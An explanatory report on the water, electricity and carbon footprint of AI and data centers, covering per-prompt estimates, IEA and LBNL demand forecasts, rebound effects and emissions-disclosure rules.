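Almost all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. Air or liquid carries the heat away from the chips, usually without consuming water. Many data centers then release the heat outdoors through cooling towers, which evaporate water. Minerals build up in the water that remains, so operators regularly drain some of it and add fresh water. All the water a tower takes in counts as withdrawal, and the part that evaporates, roughly 80% in a well-run tower, counts as consumption.

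Some sites cool with outside air and evaporate water only on hot days. Others use dry coolers, which need no water but use more electricity. The term "closed-loop" may refer only to the cooling of the chips. In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a data center with a closed loop that has still secured 8 million gallons (30 million liters) of water a day for hot weather. They also found that on-site water consumption at five of the largest US operators ranged from 0.10 to 1.36 liters per kilowatt-hour in 2024.

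Generating the electricity also uses water. Coal, gas and nuclear plants evaporate it for cooling, and more evaporates from reservoirs behind dams. For the average US kilowatt-hour, power plants withdraw about 43.8 liters and consume 3.1, returning most of the rest to its source. Chip factories need very pure water to wash silicon wafers, but so few manufacturers publish figures that most estimates leave this water out.

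### The bottle of water

The best-known estimate comes from Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, a group that includes Ren. They calculated that GPT-3 consumed a 500 mL bottle of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length responses, using this formula:

water = server energy × (on-site liters per kWh + PUE × liters per kWh of electricity generated)

For the energy, they relied on OpenAI's statement that GPT-3 used about 0.4 kWh to generate 100 pages of text, or 0.004 kWh per page. With average values for Microsoft's US data centers, one response comes to:

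0.004 kWh × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.142) = 0.0169 liters

A response uses about 17 mL of water, so a 500 mL bottle covers about 30 responses. Only 2.2 mL of that evaporates at the data center. The rest goes to generating electricity, so water use depends heavily on location. A bottle covers about 70 responses in Ireland but only 10 or 11 in Washington State, where hydroelectric reservoirs lose a lot of water. Washington's electricity is low in carbon, so a company that chooses sites by carbon alone can increase its water use.

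Li and colleagues considered 0.004 kWh per prompt conservative for a model of GPT-3's size, but it is 17 times Google's 2025 median for Gemini. At about 1 mL of water per median Gemini prompt, including the water used to generate electricity, a 500 mL bottle would cover roughly 500 prompts.

Later accounts of the estimate often omit its conditions. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) names GPT-3 for the water used in training but applies the bottle figure to "AI responses" in general. ITdaily attributes to Ren the claim that a Gemini prompt uses 50 mL once indirect water is included, but 50 mL is the upper end of the GPT-3 estimate. Elsworth and colleagues compared that 50 mL with their own figure of 0.26 mL, which covers only cooling. TechRound repeats a still larger figure, the Washington Post's calculation that GPT-4 uses slightly more than a bottle of water for one 100-word email.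 That is at least ten times the paper's figure per response.

Water withdrawal is also sometimes confused with consumption. Li and colleagues projected that AI worldwide would withdraw 4.2–6.6 billion cubic meters of water in 2027, about half of the United Kingdom's annual withdrawal, but consume only 0.38–0.60 billion. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* gives the withdrawal range as AI's "water footprint", a term that Li and colleagues normally use for consumption.

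### Local scarcity and summer peaks

A liter evaporated in a wet region does less harm than a liter taken from a shrinking aquifer. According to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*, the US West and Southwest have about 20% of the country's servers but account for around 70% of the industry's water scarcity footprint, a measure that gives more weight to water used where it is scarce.

The timing of water use also matters, because water utilities have to build pipes and treatment plants for the hottest day of the year. Han and colleagues found that a data center's highest daily use is often six times its daily average and sometimes more than ten times. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) puts the ratio for typical users of public water at 1.5 to 2.5. In an extreme case, a Microsoft facility in Wisconsin requested 700,000 gallons for its peak day, compared with a daily average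 of 23,000.

Many towns have little spare water capacity. Han and colleagues estimate that a data center with 100 megawatts of computing equipment and evaporative cooling generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons of water a day at its peak, and more in hot climates. In the most recent national survey, from 2006, the average US community water system had 0.72 million gallons a day of spare treatment capacity. In Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water" when a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day.

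Dry cooling would reduce demand on the water system but increase demand on the grid. Company disclosures suggest that water-cooled data centers can use 25–35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer, when demand for power is highest. NIST suggests measuring water consumption, though its description of the risk does not mention water. An annual total would not show peak water use or local shortages.

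### A year of prompts and one agent task

Someone who sends 50 simple prompts a day at Google's median uses, in a year:

50 × 365 × 0.24 Wh = 4,380 Wh, or 4.4 kWh

Generating that electricity emits about 1.5 kg of CO2e, based on Google's location-based emission factor. This is roughly 1/800 of one passenger's emissions on a return flight between New York and San Francisco. Cooling for the prompts consumes 4.7 liters of water, and generating the electricity consumes another 14 liters at the US average rate.

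An agent task that uses 1,000 times as much energy as a prompt takes 240 Wh, which is within Bahi's range for such tasks. Eighteen of these tasks use about as much energy as a year of the chat use above. A person who gave an agent one every day would use 88 kWh a year, 20 times as much as the person who only chats.

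## Data-center demand forecasts and disclosure

Companies do not publish their full request counts or the mean energy per request, so forecasters cannot calculate the total energy used to run generative AI from individual requests. They start instead with the electricity that whole data centers use.

### All data centers, AI data centers and generative AI

Most forecasts cover all data centers, including those that store files, stream video and process payments. Some also give a figure for AI-focused data centers, which operators build around AI chips. Neither figure is a total for generative AI, because AI-focused sites also run systems that rank advertisements or recommend videos, and some generative models run in ordinary data centers.

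All the world's data centers used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA. That is 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh that the agency gives for world consumption in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50%. These two growth rates set a rough upper limit on what AI-focused sites used:

485 − (485 ÷ 1.17) = about 70 TWh of growth at all data centers

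If AI-focused sites used *x* TWh in 2025, their growth was *x* − (*x* ÷ 1.5) = *x* ÷ 3

*x* ÷ 3 ≤ 70, so *x* ≤ about 210 TWh

The limit holds if consumption at other data centers did not fall, so AI-focused sites probably used less than half of the total.

The best-known uses of generative AI account for little of AI's electricity use. A billion ChatGPT messages a day at 0.34 Wh each use 0.12 TWh a year, and the training run of 10^26 operations estimated earlier would use 0.05 TWh. The IEA calculates that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year. The rest must come from other work, such as agents, video, experiments and AI built into other products, but no published data show how much each uses.

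Headlines often blur the distinction between AI-focused data centers and all data centers. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030* (2025) applies the label "AI data centres" to an IEA figure for all data centers. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* and Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) give different figures because "triple" refers to AI-focused sites and "double" to all data centers.

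### Projections to 2030 and 2035

In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centers would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. A year earlier it had projected 945 TWh, slightly more than Japan's total consumption, as The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported.

The forecast barely changed even though spending on data centers rose sharply. Slides for the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attribute this to bottlenecks in the supply of energy and technology. Developers are waiting for grid connections and gas turbines, and the agency expects a shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. It considers the most aggressive scenarios for the next few years less likely than before, but thinks demand could be higher after 2030.

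The projection assumes that growth in AI-focused consumption will slow from 50% in 2025 to an average of about 25% a year between 2025 and 2030. Consumption would triple over those five years, whereas continued growth at 50% would multiply it by 7.6. If the bottlenecks ease early, the forecast will be too low.

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, gives a figure of about 1,000 TWh for 2030. This is about 5% higher than the April figure, though part of the difference may be rounding. According to Euronews, the new figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on policies that governments have adopted or put forward. The range of possible outcomes is much wider, and in the highest case in the IEA's 2025 report, consumption tripled by 2030.

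In April, the IEA projected that data-center carbon emissions would double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions. That implies roughly 175 million tonnes now, or 0.36 kg per kWh. In the November outlook, emissions rise by 70% by 2030, according to Kitson (2026) in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. From the same starting point, that would bring them to about 300 million tonnes, so the two reports are compatible.

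Emissions grow more slowly than electricity use because average emissions per kilowatt-hour fall by about 15% over the period. Emissions also depend heavily on location. Kitson reports that in 2030 natural gas is expected to supply around 60% of the electricity for US data centers, coal is expected to supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centers in China, and renewables are expected to meet around 70% of demand in the European Union.

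Companies' own market-based totals may be much lower. The IEA (2026) found that data-center companies had signed contracts for renewable electricity equivalent to almost half the sector's current consumption. But *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that demand is growing faster than technology companies' purchases of green power, and that gas and coal plants account for most of the added emissions.

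### Counting chips and counting grid requests

The main US forecast comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center. Its *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi et al., 2024) estimated that US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, and projected that they would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7% to 12%. That range implies growth of 13% to 27% a year. The IEA expects total US electricity consumption to grow by close to 2% a year to 2030 (*The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*).

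Shehabi and colleagues worked from equipment shipments. They estimated how many servers of each type were in use, multiplied by the power each draws, and added cooling and other overhead. With the assumptions used earlier for an H100 (600 watts, 20% for surrounding equipment and a PUE of 1.2), a million chips running all year would use:

1,000,000 × 0.6 kW × 1.2 × 1.2 × 8,760 hours = 7.6 billion kWh, or 7.6 TWh

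This method counts hardware that manufacturers have sold or can plausibly make, so factory capacity limits the forecast. Its weak points are its assumptions about how heavily the chips are used, how long they stay in service and which country they are installed in. Uncertainty about these factors and future sales explains much of the width of the laboratory's range.

Utilities and grid operators more often start their forecasts from the connection requests they receive. A developer who has not chosen a site may apply to three utilities for the same 1-gigawatt project, so adding up the applications would count it as 3 gigawatts. Some projects never find funding or customers. Even completed sites may draw less power than their connections allow because, as the IEA points out, data centers often start with oversized connections and fill up with servers gradually.

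The IET reports that 140 proposed data centers in Britain could need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's peak demand. Running at full power all year, they would use 438 TWh, about 90% of what all the world's data centers used in 2025. Developers are very unlikely to build all of them, so the figure reflects interest in building but is a poor forecast of demand.

Connection requests can also miss demand, because a site that never connects to the grid does not appear in a utility's queue. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation may be powering data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Satellite images provide a partial check on both methods by showing which projects are under construction. According to 金融界, the IEA now uses such images to monitor 93 large AI data centers.

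### Whether efficiency will contain the total

Some analysts expect efficiency gains to keep total energy use under control. Their argument assumes that the energy used per task will keep falling and that the number of tasks will grow more slowly than efficiency improves. The evidence for the first assumption is good, since the IEA puts the recent fall in energy per task at tenfold or more a year.

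The best precedent for efficiency gains nearly offsetting growth in computing comes from the 2010s. *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) found that the amount of computing in the world's data centers rose 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their energy use rose only 6%, to 205 TWh. Computing grew by about 26% a year, but the energy used per unit of computing fell by about 20% a year. Forecasts that assumed energy use would grow in line with computing were therefore much too high.

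But some of those savings are hard to repeat. Companies moved work out of small, inefficient server rooms into very large data centers, and used software to run many jobs on one server instead of leaving machines mostly idle. PUE cannot fall below 1, and the largest operators are already near 1.1. Better chips and models can still save a lot of energy, but the most efficient sites can save little more on cooling and power conversion.

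The second premise did not hold in 2025. If energy per task fell tenfold while consumption at AI-focused sites rose by half, those sites completed about 15 times as many tasks of constant difficulty. This figure is rough because the sites also train models and the tenfold fall may not apply to every kind of task. The IEA reports that major providers' active users tripled over the past year, so user growth alone cannot explain the increase. Heavier use and more training probably account for much of the rest.

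Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) go further in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, arguing that efficiency can itself increase consumption. This is known as Jevons' paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. When a task gets cheaper, people do more of it and companies find new uses for it. For example, an agent that calls a model hundreds of times would have been too expensive for most purposes at 2023 prices.

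The growth in 2025 fits this argument but does not prove it. Models also became more capable, and investors funded data centers because they expected future revenue, so demand would probably have grown even without efficiency gains. To measure the rebound, researchers would need to know how much usage responds to price, and companies do not publish that data. The growth does show that rapid efficiency gains are not enough to stop total demand from rising. While power is scarce, a more efficient chip may let an operator do more work with the same grid connection instead of using less power.

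### How much energy AI could save

AI can also reduce energy use elsewhere, for example by tuning industrial processes or helping grid operators send more power through existing lines. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, equivalent to 3% of the world's final energy consumption. This is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times the projected electricity use of all data centers in 2030, although the comparison is loose because the savings include fuels as well as electricity.

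The estimate depends on overcoming substantial barriers to wider adoption. In an IEA survey, energy companies' largest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. Open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the energy sector is still struggling to adopt the tools. Whether the 13 exajoules are saved therefore depends on other people's decisions, but data centers will use their electricity either way.

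The IEA also estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. An increase at the upper end would cancel all the energy savings from AI. Many of those savings come from control and forecasting systems that do not generate text or images, so they are a weak reason to ignore a chatbot's footprint.

### What outsiders can check

Most developers publish too little for anyone to check their environmental footprint. In *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues found that disclosure by developers of notable AI models increased until about 2022, then declined as companies released more commercial models without technical details. They also found that in May 2025, 84% of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, went to models with no environmental disclosure.

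Fewer than 0.2% of the models on Hugging Face disclose any footprint, according to a 2026 count. That number somewhat overstates the problem, because the site hosts many small variants that hardly anyone uses. The OpenRouter figure is a better guide to what users can find out, though it leaves out people who use chatbots directly.

Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues argue that misinformation fills the gap, and trace how it spreads. One example is the claim that training an AI model emits as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes. It comes from the same 2019 estimate of an architecture search as NIST's 300 flights. Another example is the claim that a ChatGPT request uses ten times as much energy as a Google search. In 2023 Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Others combined his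 remark, which was about money, with a 2009 Google figure of 0.3 Wh per search to get 3 Wh per request, about nine times OpenAI's later figure for an average query.

### Reporting rules and voluntary labels

NIST's suggested actions are voluntary, but some governments require related reporting. The main examples are the EU's AI Act and Energy Efficiency Directive, California's climate disclosure law SB 253, and Texas's law on large electricity users, SB 6. This section includes the AI Energy Score, a voluntary label, for comparison.

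| Scheme | Who reports | What | To whom | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Known or estimated energy consumption of the model | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment | Energy, water, heat reuse and renewable energy | A European database, every year | Mostly as national and EU totals |
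| California SB 253 | Companies with revenue above $1 billion that do business in the state | Greenhouse gas emissions of the whole company | A state reporting program, every year | Yes |
| Texas SB 6 | New users of 75 megawatts or more | Whether they have a similar request elsewhere in the state | The local utility | Not required |
| AI Energy Score | Any developer that chooses to | Energy used by the AI chips on a standard test | A public leaderboard | Yes |

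The AI Act comes closest to what NIST suggests because its duty to document energy consumption applies to individual models. Developers who do not know a model's energy consumption can estimate it from the computing resources used. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough for the Act to class them as a systemic risk. The Act does not specify whether "energy consumption" means training, inference or both. Developers who fill in the form in the EU's voluntary code of practice report the energy used in training, but only the amount of computation used in inference.

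The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It appears not to have changed the energy duty. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not change that part of the Act.

The Energy Efficiency Directive gives regulators data on individual buildings but does not separate AI from other work. Operators must also publish some of this information, except where it is a trade secret. SB 253 makes figures public, but they cover everything a company does. Neither would let a customer compare two AI models. SB 6 is useful mainly to forecasters because it helps Texas utilities identify projects they would otherwise count twice.

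US Senator Edward Markey's Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024 would have ordered a government study and had NIST set up a system for voluntary reporting by developers. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Federal surveys of electricity use can also face legal challenges. In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the US energy statistics agency, used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. A mining company and an industry group sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the data it had collected. The dispute was largely about the emergency procedure, so it does not rule out surveying data centers through the normal process.

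Hugging Face, Salesforce and other partners launched the AI Energy Score in February 2025. They measure how much energy a model uses for 1,000 requests on the same type of chip and give it one to five stars relative to other models on the same task. This makes models easy to compare, but the score leaves out the energy used by other processors, idle machines and cooling. In Google's figures for Gemini, those made up more than 40% of the energy per prompt. Developers of closed models can run the test themselves and submit the results, but they are not required to.

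For carbon, the Green Software Foundation's Software Carbon Intensity became an international standard, ISO/IEC 21031, in 2024:

score = (energy × carbon intensity + embodied emissions) ÷ units of work

A unit of work could be one prompt or one user. Under the standard, companies cannot subtract offsets and must include a share of hardware manufacture, which settles two of the choices that NIST left open. Companies still choose the unit and the boundary of the software, so two scores are comparable only if those match.

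### The case against mandatory reporting

Companies have commercial reasons to keep energy figures private. A competitor who knows a model's energy use per request and the chips it runs on can estimate the model's size and running costs. Confidential reporting, as under the AI Act, largely avoids this problem but does not give customers or researchers the figures. Annual totals for training and inference would reveal less than per-request figures and would still be enough to check a forecast.

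Opponents of mandatory disclosure can also point to the lack of an agreed method. If a law required companies to report a model's "footprint", a company that counted manufacturing and power-plant water would look far worse than one that left them out. This is a good reason to define what the footprint includes before requiring companies to report it, but a weaker reason to delay disclosure indefinitely, because energy in kilowatt-hours is much easier to define than carbon or water.

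Cost is also a concern, especially for small developers. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 93, which would have required data centers to report their expected and actual water use to their water suppliers. He was reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements without understanding their full effect on businesses and consumers. A high reporting threshold would limit the burden on small companies and could still cover a large share of training emissions, because the largest models account for much of them.

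The IEA calls for greater disclosure from technology companies because utilities have to decide what to build years before demand arrives, and better projections would help them match their investments to what data centers will use. Another reason for disclosure is that electricity prices do not reflect the strain on local aquifers. Both reasons apply even though reporting saves no energy by itself, data centers already have a financial reason to use less electricity, and governments that want lower emissions can regulate power plants directly.
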